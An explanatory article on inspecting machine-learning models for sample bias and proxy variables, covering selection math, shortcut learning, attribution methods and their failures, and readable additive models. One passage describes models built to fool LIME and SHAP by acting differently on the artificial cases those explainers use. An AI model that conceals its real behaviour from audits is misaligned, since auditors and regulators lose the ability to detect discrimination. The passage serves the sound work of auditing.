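# Inspecting what a model has learned to find sample bias and surrogate variables before deployment

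## What are sample bias and surrogate-variable bias, and why do test scores miss them?

Model inspection means working out which parts of its input a model relies on and checking the result against what people already know about the subject. Developers use it before release to look for two faults. Sample bias is a difference between the data a model learned from and the population it will be used on, caused by how cases were selected, recorded or labelled. Surrogate-variable bias is error or unfairness that arises because a model relies on a variable that stands in for another, or was trained to predict a stand-in. A model can have either fault and still score well on the usual test, because the test cases are drawn from the same data.

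The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) repeats a definition of a model as a mathematical construct that makes predictions from new data and results from a training algorithm learning from earlier data. Once the learning is over, the model is fitted. Its inputs, X, are whatever it receives about a case, such as a patient's age or the pixels of an X-ray. Its target, Y, is what it predicts, such as whether the patient has pneumonia. The training data are past cases with recorded inputs and targets, and the recorded value of the target is the case's label.

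A model could do well on its training data by memorising them, so developers use a held-out test. They keep back part of the dataset, often a random fifth, and score the fitted model on that part. A good score means that the model has learned patterns that run through the whole dataset, but those patterns may not exist outside it.

### Sample bias

The standard formal statement of sample bias uses a marker, S, which equals 1 for every case that entered the data and 0 for every case that did not. People will use the model on cases from the distribution P(X, Y), but the model learns from P(X, Y | S = 1), which covers only the cases that entered the data. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (Liu, Wang and Altman, 2026) gives the example of a model meant for all patients in the United States but trained on records from one hospital. S is 1 for patients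 who attended that hospital, and income, education and disability all affect who attends.

Bayes' rule connects the two distributions, as Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008), in *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory*, set out:

P(x, y) = [P(S = 1) / P(S = 1 | x, y)] × P(x, y | S = 1)

The fraction serves as a weight, so a kind of case that was half as likely as average to enter the data counts double. Exact weights correct the bias completely, as long as every kind of case had some chance of being included. Developers rarely have exact weights because they rarely know why each case was included.

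The damage from selection depends on what determined it. If selection depended only on the inputs X, their relation to the outcome Y stays the same. A dataset with too few old patients, for example, may still be accurate about those it includes, though a model will learn less about them. If selection also depended on the outcome, or on something related to it, the relation changes. *Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks* (2022) describes this as the model learning P(Y | X, S) in place of P(Y | X).

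Ravishankar, Mo and colleagues, in *Provable Detection of Propagating Sampling Bias in Prediction Models*, study a version of this that affects a single subgroup. They call it differential sampling bias, and they measure it by a number Δ, the factor by which uneven sampling multiplies the odds of the outcome within the subgroup:

P(Y = 1 | x) in the biased data = Δp / (Δp + 1 − p), where p is the true probability

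If 20% of a group really reoffend and Δ is 2, the biased data show a reoffending rate of 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.8), or one third. Drawing too many women who reoffended into a dataset is differential sampling bias, but drawing too many women overall is not, as long as the women in the dataset reoffend at their true rate.

An experiment tested this on public records of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida. The training data was resampled so that women who had been rearrested were up to ten times as likely to be drawn as women who had not, while the test data was left unchanged. A logistic regression, which adds up a weighted contribution from each input, then overestimated women's risk by almost exactly the predicted amount. In a second run, the bias was put into white women only. The regression had no term for that combination, so it spread the error over all women and all white people. Sampling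 bias in one group can therefore appear in the model as error across broader groups, which makes its source harder to trace.

They also estimated Δ in real data on 760,489 stops that New York police made between 2008 and 2012 on suspicion of weapon possession. They compared these stops with a hypothetical policy of making only those with at least a 10% chance of finding a weapon, which would have kept 4.8% of the stops and recovered 46% of the weapons. Within the subgroup that their audit picked out, the actual stops raised the odds that the stopped person was Black by a factor of 2.675 relative to that policy. They describe the hypothetical policy only as "less biased", since it still reflects police decisions about which neighbourhoods to patrol.

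### Selecting, recording, labelling

The marker S indicates who was included in the sample. Problems can also arise later, when someone records the inputs or assigns the labels. These stages are worth distinguishing because they leave different traces.

Google's glossary of fairness terms illustrates selection bias with a survey that asks the front row of a cinema how much they enjoyed the film. Everyone there chose to see the film, people in the front row may be keener than those at the back, and people with strong opinions are more likely to return the form. *A survey on bias in machine learning research* (Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski, 2023) describes a worldwide map of litter that volunteers built through an app first available only in English. Most contributors lived in Britain, so a naive reader of the map would conclude that Britain has more litter than India.

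Recording faults are often artefacts, meaning patterns that come from how the data were collected or processed rather than from the thing under study. The same survey describes a breast-cancer project whose results looked too good. The team re-examined the mammograms and found that some had a strip of white pixels near the edge, caused by a misaligned part in the X-ray machine. Radiologists tend to overlook such strips. In this dataset the strips appeared only in images from cancer patients, apparently because the team had collected the rarer cancer cases over a longer period, and they added about 7 percentage points to the model's accuracy. Ordinary health records can mislead a model in subtler ways. IMDRF warns that they reflect what patients could afford or preferred, as well as how ill they were, and a well-known pneumonia model went wrong because its records reflected how doctors had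 already treated the patients.

Finally, labels come from people or other software, and both make mistakes. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski cite an average error rate of 3.3% in commonly used datasets and over 17% in one large collection of web images. Random errors mostly make what a model learns less precise, but systematic errors lead it to learn something false. For example, if one annotator marks a smashed bottle as a single piece of litter and another marks every shard, a model trained on their work partly learns who did the marking. Collecting more data in the same way reduces random error but does not fix systematic error.

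### Surrogate variables

A surrogate variable, more often called a proxy, stands in for another variable that is unmeasured, left out or forbidden. "Surrogate-variable bias" is not a standard phrase, and Google's glossary has an entry for "proxy" but none for "surrogate". *Big Data, Data Science, and Civil Rights* (Barocas, Bradley and colleagues, 2017) does use the word, describing a person's place of residence as acting as a surrogate for race.

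A surrogate variable can be an input to the model or the target it is trained to predict. A common surrogate input is the postal code, from which a lender's model can recover much of what it would have learned from an applicant's income or ethnicity. Deleting the ethnicity column does not remove that information if the postal code stays. Google's *Datasets*, a lesson for developers, gives the example of a surrogate target at a company that wants to send helmet coupons to people who own bicycles. The company's records don't show who owns a bicycle, but they show who recently bought one, so the developers train the model to predict that instead. Most recent buyers are owners, but some bought the bicycle as a gift, and many owners bought theirs years ago.

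Surrogates are not a fault in themselves, because many things that people want to predict can't be measured directly. NIST, the American standards institute, gives the example of "employment suitability", which systems approximate through things like area of residence or level of education. Problems start when the surrogate doesn't match what it stands in for, and they are worst when mismatches are more common for some people than for others.

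### Two hospitals

A spurious correlation is an association between an input and the target that holds in the training data but may not hold in use. A shortcut is a spurious correlation that a model has learned to rely on. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) complain that several research communities study this problem under different names and seldom cite each other. One of those names, "Clever Hans", comes from a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues unrelated to the sums. Delzer and Bender explain that neural networks are prone to the same thing because, when several cues predict the target, training tends to settle on the one that is easiest to fit.

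An invented example shows how this affects a test score. A dataset holds 1,000 chest X-rays, half from hospital A and half from hospital B. Hospital A treats serious cases, so 450 of its 500 patients are ill, compared with 50 of 500 at hospital B. Each hospital prints its own tag in the corner of its images. A model learns to use only the tag, answering "ill" for A and "not ill" for B. Its users then apply it to 1,000 new patients, and half of those from each hospital are ill.

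| Patients | Ill | Not ill | Model's answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A, dataset | 450 | 50 | ill | 450 |
| Hospital B, dataset | 50 | 450 | not ill | 450 |
| Hospital A, in use | 250 | 250 | ill | 250 |
| Hospital B, in use | 250 | 250 | not ill | 250 |

The model is right for 900 of the 1,000 patients in the dataset. A random held-out fifth has about the same mix, with roughly 90 ill patients among 100 from A and 10 among 100 from B, so the held-out score is also about 90%. In use, the tag carries no information about illness, so the model is right only half the time.

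That test correctly measured accuracy under P(X, Y | S = 1). More generally, Barocas and colleagues state that validation on data held out from the same sample will not reveal a bias in how the sample was drawn. Ravishankar and colleagues could detect the bias they had planted only because their test data did not contain it.

The score can also lead a team to choose the wrong model. Suppose a second model uses the lungs instead of the tag and is right 85% of the time at any hospital. It scores five points lower on the held-out test, so a team that picks the higher score will release the model that relies on the tag.

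### What else could give the fault away

In a sense, the dataset contains the evidence. The model fails on every patient who breaks the pattern, the 50 healthy ones at A and the 50 ill ones at B, so its worst-group accuracy (its accuracy in the subgroup where it does worst) is zero. But someone has to think of dividing the patients by hospital tag to calculate that number, and a held-out set of 200 contains only about 20 patients who break the pattern. Delzer and Bender found that the scarcity of these cases is a serious practical obstacle because it makes choosing between models unreliable.

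Weighting the cases would also work. The dataset has 50 healthy patients from A where a fair sample would have 250, so each should count five times, and each ill patient from A should count 250/450, or about 0.56 times. At B, the two weights are swapped. The 900 correct answers then add up to 500, and the score falls to its true 50%. But these weights came from knowing the population in advance. Cortes and colleagues show how to estimate weights from unlabelled cases when selection depends only on the inputs. Here selection also depended on the diagnosis, and counting hospital tags on unlabelled X-rays would not reveal the imbalance, because half would come from each hospital, as in the dataset.

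Liu and colleagues propose a method that needs less data. It requires full population data on a few variables that drive selection, and only averages and variances for the rest, which censuses and registries often publish. From these it computes an upper limit on the model's expected error in the population. Their motivating case is a sepsis model that developers trained on data from three healthcare systems and hospitals then used nationally. Such a limit could give a developer reason to worry, but it would not identify the tag as the problem.

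Testing on patients from elsewhere can help, and regulators ask for it. Under IMDRF's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025), developers should consider every way in which test data might depend on training data, including shared sites and equipment, and should do as much external validation as the risk warrants. But outside data are often expensive or unavailable to the developer, and even when available, they may not reveal surrogate variables. For example, postal codes can predict loan defaults well in another city even when a lender should not use them. Similarly, a model trained on bicycle purchases will pass any test whose labels are also purchases.

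So a developer needs evidence other than a score. One way to get it is to look at what the model uses and then ask whether it should. *Understanding Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) does this on a small scale with a model that screens job applicants. In its training data, graduates of one university had been invited unusually often. When the user changes only the university on an application, the recommendation turns into a clear invitation. The same test works on the X-rays. Swapping the tag while keeping the lungs the same flips the model's answer, so a single image shows a reliance on the tag that could not be seen from the 90% score.

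Deciding whether the model should use a feature requires someone who knows both the subject and where the model will be used. Any radiologist can say that a printed tag is not a sign of disease. Yet if the model were used only at these two hospitals, and A kept receiving the serious cases, the tag would remain informative and the 90% score would hold up. The tag would still be useless for telling ill patients from healthy ones within either hospital, which is presumably what the doctors there wanted the model to do.

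## How do you read which inputs drive a model, and when does the reading mislead?

Swapping the hospital tag on an X-ray tests an input that someone already suspects. A model that predicts from a table of named inputs, such as age, income and blood pressure, may have hundreds of them, so developers would rather have a score for each one. Several general methods produce such scores, but the scores measure different things, and much of the trouble starts when a developer interprets one kind as if it were another.

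### Ways to score an input

The simplest case is a linear model, f(x) = b + β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ. The coefficient β₁ is the change in the prediction when x₁ rises by one unit and the other inputs stay fixed. Coefficients describe the whole model because they are the same for every case. Their size depends on the units of the inputs, so developers usually rescale the inputs before comparing coefficients.

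Most models have no such coefficients. The alternative is to feed the model altered data and watch the output. Permutation importance, which the statistician Leo Breiman introduced for one family of models in 2001, shuffles one input among the cases and measures how much worse the predictions get. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define a general version that they call model reliance:

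MR(f) = e_switch(f) / e_orig(f)

Here e_orig is the model's average error on intact data, and e_switch is its average error when each case's value of the input is replaced with another case's value. A ratio of 2 means the error doubles, and a ratio of 1 means the model's accuracy does not depend on the input. The ratio describes the model as a whole, and calculating it requires the true labels.

A developer can also delete the input, retrain the model and compare the two models' errors. Fisher and colleagues call this algorithm reliance, because it compares two models from the same training procedure. It shows whether the developer could manage without the input, but doesn't measure how much the existing model uses it.

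Partial dependence gives a curve for the whole model. The developer sets the input to a chosen value v in every case, averages the predictions, and repeats this for other values:

PD(v) = average over cases of f(v, the case's other inputs)

Averaging can hide an input's effect. If the input raises the prediction for half the cases and lowers it equally for the rest, the curve is flat.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, explain one prediction at a time. Start from the average prediction, reveal the case's inputs one by one, and note how far the expected prediction moves as each is revealed. The size of the move depends on what was already known, so the method averages over every possible order:

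φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, and v(S) is the expected prediction when only the inputs in S are known. The values for one case add up to the difference between its prediction and the average prediction. An exact calculation averages over all 2ᵖ subsets of the p inputs (*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, 2026), which is over a billion subsets for 30 inputs. Software such as the SHAP package therefore uses approximations, or shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

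There are two common ways to define v(S), depending on how one fills in the unknown inputs:

- Interventional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]. The unknown inputs come from randomly chosen cases, whatever the known inputs are.
- Conditional, also called observational: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. The unknown inputs come from cases that match the known ones.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives the interventional value for a linear model as βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where μᵢ is the input's average.

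LIME also explains a single prediction. It generates artificial cases close to the real one, collects the model's predictions for them, and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to those predictions. The simple model's coefficients are the scores, which describe how the prediction responds to changes in the neighborhood of the real case. The user chooses the size of that neighborhood.

### Two identical inputs

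The two-hospital dataset from the previous section shows how far these scores can diverge. Suppose each record contains the hospital twice, as the tag on the image and as a site code in the file. Both are 1 for hospital A and 0 for hospital B. The "tag model" predicts f = tag. The "split model" predicts f = 0.5 × tag + 0.5 × code. The two models give the same answer for all 1,000 patients, are right for 900 of them, and have an average squared error of 0.1.

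Shuffling the tags makes the tag model's predictions unrelated to illness, so they are wrong half the time and the error rises from 0.1 to 0.5, a ratio of 5. In the split model, a shuffled tag still agrees with the code half the time, and the error in those cases stays at 0.1. In the other half, the model outputs 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 whether or not the patient is ill. The average error is 0.175, a ratio of 1.75.

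For a patient from hospital A, both models predict 1 and the average prediction is 0.5, so the Shapley values of the two inputs must add up to 0.5. The interventional formula gives the tag all of this in the tag model and half of it in the split model. The conditional formula gives each input 0.25 in both models, because either input determines the other. Whichever comes first moves the expected prediction from 0.5 to 1, the other then adds nothing, and each comes first in half the orders.

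| Method | What it describes | Tag model (tag, code) | Split model (tag, code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | whole model | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Permutation, error ratio | whole model | 5, 1 | 1.75, 1.75 |
| Refitting without the input, error ratio | training procedure | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Partial dependence, rise from 0 to 1 | whole model | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Interventional Shapley value | one patient | 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |
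| Conditional Shapley value | one patient | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| LIME, varying the inputs separately | one patient | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

No held-out test can distinguish these models, but five of the seven scores differ between them. A model with weights of 2 and −1 also makes the same predictions, and its interventional values for this patient are 1 and −0.5. More generally, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) states that when two inputs are perfectly correlated, the interventional and conditional values of an input can differ by any factor. A reported "Shapley value" is therefore ambiguous unless the report says which kind it is.

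The models do differ, though. If hospital A buys a printer that leaves its tag off, the tag model will classify every patient there as healthy, while the split model will output 0.5. The scores that separate the models reflect how they behave on combinations of inputs missing from the data. Refitting and conditional Shapley values measure the information in the data, which is the same for both models.

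Researchers disagree about which kind of Shapley value is right. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) analyze an abstract version of the tag model's case and object that the conditional method gives half the credit to an input that the model ignores. They want to know what happens to the output when someone changes an input, so they favor the interventional method. Chen and colleagues think the choice depends on the purpose, and they give an example in favor of each method.

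Their first example is a model trained on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, to predict which borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's inputs by interventional and by conditional Shapley values, then set the top-ranked inputs to their averages, one after another. Predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking, since the conditional one placed some inputs that the model barely used near the top. In the other example, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 genes out of 1,000 and fitted a model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 because it also gave credit to genes that the model didn't use.

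Interventional and conditional values are both useful for inspecting a model for bias. Interventional values help predict what the model will do if the tag changes. Conditional values can reveal that information about the hospital reaches the model by another route. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement, using survey data on 25,535 Americans. Body mass index was not an input, so its interventional value was zero, but its conditional value was not, because it correlates with inputs the model uses. If the omitted variable were ethnicity, a nonzero conditional value could show that the model uses inputs correlated with ethnicity.

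### Correlated inputs

Inputs are rarely perfect copies of each other, but partial correlation is common. When inputs are correlated, permutation, partial dependence, interventional Shapley values and often LIME feed the model impossible cases, such as a person 190 cm tall who weighs 12 kg. The model learned nothing about such people, so its output for them is more or less arbitrary, but it still goes into the score. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) points out that shuffling one of two correlated inputs removes its information and also breaks the relation between them, which the model may depend on. An input can therefore look important even when another input makes it redundant. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) calls partial dependence unsuitable for correlated inputs.

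Refitting errs in the opposite direction, by understating the importance of correlated inputs. In the simulations of *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025), most refitting-based scores did this, and in some settings Shapley values did too. In an extreme case from the table above, refitting gives the tag and the code a ratio of 1 each, so a developer who looked only at that row would conclude that the hospital does not matter, even though the models use nothing else.

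Conditional methods avoid impossible cases, but the developer must estimate how every subset of inputs depends on the rest. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) lists this as a disadvantage compared with interventional methods. Chen and colleagues made these estimates by assuming that the inputs follow a normal distribution, but that assumption does not hold for inputs such as tags or postal codes.

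Scoring correlated inputs as a group is often easier. Fisher's definition of model reliance allows this because the shuffled "input" can be several columns. Shuffling the tag and the code together raises the error to 0.5 in both models, a ratio of 5, and the disagreement disappears. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives a theoretical reason for grouping, which is that group scores can represent some very simple functions of correlated inputs that separate scores cannot. Someone still has to choose the groups, and a group score doesn't show which member to remove.

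### Inputs that help without being related to the target

A suppressor variable improves a model's predictions although it has no relation to the target. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain this with brain recordings. One channel picks up a brain signal s plus interference d from the heartbeat, so x₁ = s + d. A second channel picks up only the heartbeat, so x₂ = d. The best model recovers the brain signal by subtracting the second channel from the first, s = x₁ − x₂, which gives them weights of 1 and −1. Someone judging by the size of the weights would conclude that both channels matter equally, although the second contains no information about the brain signal.

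A linear classifier can even give an uninformative input more weight than an informative one. In another of their examples, the two classes differ only in the first of two channels. That channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the class, compared with 0.04 for the second. The best linear classifier combines the channels to reach a correlation of 0.92, giving the second channel twice the weight of the first. Haufe and colleagues imagine a surgeon who uses such weights to locate a brain function and cuts in the wrong place.

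More elaborate methods have the same problem. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived formulas for the outputs of a range of methods on a problem with one informative input and one suppressor. Permutation importance, measured as a difference in squared error, gives the suppressor a score of 2α²c²s₁², where c is the correlation between the noise in the two inputs, s₁ is the size of the noise in the informative one and α is a scaling constant. This score is zero only if there is no correlation or no noise to cancel. Partial dependence, LIME and both kinds of Shapley value also credit the suppressor.

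The methods that correctly gave it zero, by Wilming's standard, all use the correlations in the data as well as the model. One is the remedy that Haufe and colleagues proposed for linear models, which replaces each weight with the covariance between the input and the model's output:

aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, f(x))

In the heartbeat example, the output is s. The heartbeat does not vary with s, so its score is zero, while x₁ keeps a positive score. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) applies a similar conversion to the local weights that LIME and related methods produce. On a benchmark with known answers, this reduced the number of irrelevant inputs marked as important.

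Crediting a suppressor is a mistake under Wilming and colleagues' definition, which counts an input as important only if it has a statistical relation to the target. It is not a mistake if the question is which inputs the model uses, because the model does use the heartbeat channel and would do worse without it. An expert inspecting the model may see a large score on an irrelevant input, take it for a shortcut and have it removed, which makes the model worse. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) likewise warns that suppressors will often clash with what an expert expects.

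A simple way to tell the two apart is to check whether the input predicts the target by itself. The hospital tag does, with 90% accuracy, and the heartbeat does not. The check is less decisive on real data because, as Wilming and colleagues concede, suppressors are rarely completely unrelated to the target. A harmless suppressor can also cause errors if another clinic's sensors pick up the heartbeat at a different strength, because subtracting it will no longer cancel the interference.

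### Many models fit equally well

The tag model and the split model are two members of a large family, since any weights that add up to 1 would predict the same. Which one a developer ends up with may depend on the training software or on chance. Fisher and colleagues respond by studying all the good models together. They take every model in some class whose error is at most ε above that of a reference model, and they report the lowest and highest reliance on the input among them:

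[MCR₋, MCR₊] = [min MR(f), max MR(f)], over all f with e_orig(f) ≤ e_orig(reference) + ε

This range is called model class reliance. If even the highest value is low, no good model needs the input, and the developer can drop it with little loss of performance. If the lowest value is high, every good model depends on it. Among models that divide the weight between the tag and the code, reliance on the tag ranges from about 1 to 5. Reliance on the two together is 5 in every model, so no model can fit this dataset well with these inputs without using the hospital.

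Fisher and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Its formula is secret, but its scores for defendants in Broward County are public. The researchers fitted a flexible class of models to these scores and calculated the range of how much an accurate imitation could rely on race and sex. They concluded that race, sex and possible proxies for them were probably not the dominant factors. This conclusion assumes that at least one accurate imitation relies on these attributes as much as COMPAS does, which nobody outside the company can check. The range is also hard to calculate for complicated models, and the paper leaves the problem open for neural networks.

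Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, measured how often the reading changes with the choice among good models. SHAP rankings were unstable in 68% of 77 public datasets when they retrained the same kind of model with a different random seed. Their example is a credit model with two correlated inputs, annual income and debt-to-income ratio. Over 20 retrainings, SHAP can rank income first about half the time and the debt ratio first the other half, so a lender that has to tell applicants why it refused them would give different reasons depending on which retrained model it used.

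They also proved that no ranking of correlated inputs can be at once faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete (ranking every pair). If two inputs are interchangeable, one model may rely more on the first while an equally good model relies more on the second. A ranking faithful to each model would then change with retraining, so a ranking that is both faithful and stable has to leave the pair unranked. They recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models. This reduced reversals to below 1%, and it reports interchangeable inputs as ties.

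Averaging is a good way to learn what the data and the training procedure tend to produce. It is less useful to a lender about to release one particular model, because the average may describe none of the 25 models. A reading of that model alone is still the faithful one, as Caraker and colleagues acknowledge, but it no longer applies once the lender retrains, and someone has to inspect the new model.

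### Scores that cannot answer the question

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) describes a problem that remains even with one fixed model and independent inputs. Its theorems cover any attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over some baseline set of cases. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a method common with neural networks.

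Suppose a model predicts risk from age alone, and its prediction is 0.3 both at age 60 and on average over all patients. Completeness requires the input scores to add up to the difference between the prediction and the average, so age gets a score of zero for a 60-year-old. The score is zero whether the risk curve is flat around 60 or climbs steeply through it. If the class of possible models is rich enough, as it is for neural networks of moderate size, any score is compatible with any behaviour near the case.

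Any rule for reading such scores therefore has a worst-case specificity of at most 1 minus its worst-case sensitivity, which is what random guessing achieves. For example, a rule that is guaranteed to catch 80% of the models that respond to a watermark on an X-ray will give a false alarm at least 80% of the time for some models that ignore the watermark.

Worst cases may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They moved one input at a time by up to 10% of its range, recorded how the output changed, and checked whether the attribution scores predicted the change. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and simple gradients did much better on some of the tabular data, but no method did well on images. The image result may matter less in practice, because each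 input was a single pixel and few people inspecting a model care about one pixel.

The theorems concern small changes near one case, and they need a flexible model. With linear models the scores recover the behaviour exactly, and with additive models, the subject of the next section, a developer can simply plot each input's whole curve. For everything else, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. Suppose its output can change at most L times as fast as an input. To detect a response of at least ε when one input moves by up to δ, they try n random values, which never gives a false alarm and succeeds with probability of at least

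1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries are enough for a 92% chance. The number of queries grows quickly when inputs may act together. A watermark of ten pixels would take an estimated 20,000, which is still feasible for many models. Swapping the hospital tag is the same kind of query, but few are needed because the developer knows which change to try.

### Unrealistic queries and deliberate deception

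To measure what an input contributes, LIME and SHAP run the model without it. Most models can't accept a missing input, so the software substitutes something, such as black pixels or a placeholder word. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, study the resulting distortion, called missingness bias. One of their models correctly found a tumour in a brain scan. When they blacked out patches elsewhere and left the tumour visible, the model's answer changed to "healthy". An attribution method would then wrongly treat those patches as evidence of a tumour.

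They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on intact inputs and on inputs with parts masked. Their correction leaves the model unchanged and adds a small linear adjustment to its outputs, fitted so that predictions on masked inputs match those on the originals. On medical images, text and tables, this often worked better than retraining the model on masked data, which takes far more computation. It also improved LIME and SHAP rankings for the brain-scan model. Because the adjustment acts only on the final outputs, it can correct a general drift towards "healthy" but cannot restore what was in a particular masked region. Masking an important region should therefore still change the prediction.

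The same weakness allows deliberate deception. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built models designed to fool LIME and SHAP, exploiting the fact that these methods mostly query a model with artificial cases, which often look unlike real ones. A dishonest lender could build a model that discriminates by race when an application looks real and applies a harmless rule otherwise. The explanation would then mostly describe the harmless rule. Deception is even simpler when a forbidden input has an identical copy, because moving all the weight to the copy reduces the forbidden input's interventional Shapley value to zero.

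A developer inspecting their own model has little reason to do any of this, so it mainly concerns regulators and outside auditors. They can query the model with real applications, changing only the attribute in question, and compare its decisions across groups. Conditional Shapley values would expose the copied input, but an auditor who has never seen the training data will struggle to calculate them.

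### Using an input and causing an outcome

Even a perfectly reliable score would describe only the model, but people easily read it as a claim about the world. Janzing and colleagues separate the two by distinguishing a person's real attribute from the number entered into the model. Entering a different number changes the output, so the input is a cause of the prediction, but it need not be a cause of the thing predicted. For example, printing hospital B's tag on an X-ray from hospital A changes the model's prediction but has no effect on the patient's illness.

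The distinction matters most when someone plans to act on a score. A refused applicant may learn that the number of open bank accounts counted against them. Closing some may also change other inputs, such as their total available credit. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) criticises the usual methods for ignoring these knock-on effects and proposes a version that includes them if the user supplies a diagram of which inputs affect which. This version better predicts the model's new answer, but querying the model can't show whether the applicant has become less likely to default.

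Conditional scores follow the data more closely, but they don't show which inputs affect the outcome either. In Chen's experiment, they recovered more of the 40 genes because those genes were correlated with the ones the model had picked, but genes that do nothing can be correlated with them too. *Explainable AI needs formalization* argues that to recognise a confounder, which affects both an input and the outcome, a method must at least separate inputs that are related to the target from suppressors that are not, and that most popular methods fail to do this.

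## What do these biases look like in a model that people can read?

With an additive model, a developer can plot everything the model has learned and needs no separate scoring method. The statisticians Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani introduced these models in the 1980s. A linear model draws a straight line for each input. An additive model draws a curve of any shape, the input's shape function, and adds up the heights of the curves:

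g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

For a yes-or-no outcome, E[y] is its probability p. The baseline is β₀, and fⱼ is the curve for input j. The second sum covers a few pairs of inputs whose joint effect differs from their separate effects added together. A developer can plot each pair as a heat map. The link function g converts the probability into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Log-odds can take any value, so the curves can add up to any number without producing a probability below 0 or above 1.

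Most of the findings below come from a version called the explainable boosting machine. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* and other descriptions of it give roughly these steps:

1. Start with every curve flat. Fit a small decision tree to the model's current errors, using the first input alone, and add a small fraction of the result to that input's curve.
2. Do the same for each of the other inputs in turn, then go round again many times. The steps are so small that the order of the inputs does not matter, according to *InterpretML* (2019), which describes the software.
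3. Freeze the curves, rank all possible pairs of inputs by how well they account for the remaining errors, and fit the best few pairs in the same way.
4. Average the curves of several models fitted to different subsamples of the data, as *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) explains. The spread among these models provides error bars.

The software also shifts each curve to average zero over the training cases, so a positive height means above-average risk.

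*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes an additive model that predicts whether a patient with pneumonia will die. The table adds up the risk of an invented 86-year-old with a very high fever and a history of asthma. The baseline and the scores for age and fever come from the 2015 model. The asthma score comes from Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, who fitted a newer model to the same data and found that asthma lowered the odds of death by 20%. That gives a score of −0.22, the natural logarithm of 0.8. For simplicity, the table sets all other scores to zero.

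| Term | Score | Running total | Probability of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.20 | −2.20 | 10% |
| Age 86 | +0.35 | −1.85 | 14% |
| Temperature above 41.5°C | +1.00 | −0.85 | 30% |
| History of asthma | −0.22 | −1.07 | 26% |

Asthma multiplies the odds by 0.8 for every patient, but the change in probability depends on the patient's other scores. Asthma lowers this patient's probability from 30% to 26%, and would lower a baseline patient's from 10% to 8%.

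### The asthma rule

Any doctor would object to the last row of the table, because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. A multi-institution project first found the pattern in the mid-1990s while comparing ways to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

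Another method in the project was less accurate than the networks but produced readable rules. According to Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, one rule was that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The project's doctors thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help early, and doctors admit them at once, sometimes straight to intensive care. This care works so well that they die less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might therefore send asthma patients home.

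The team decided not to use the neural networks, which had presumably learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, such as removing the input or retraining without asthmatic patients, but they worried because they could not see what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also receive aggressive treatment and look low-risk as a result. The team chose logistic regression instead because, although it had also learned the asthma pattern, they could see the weight and change it.

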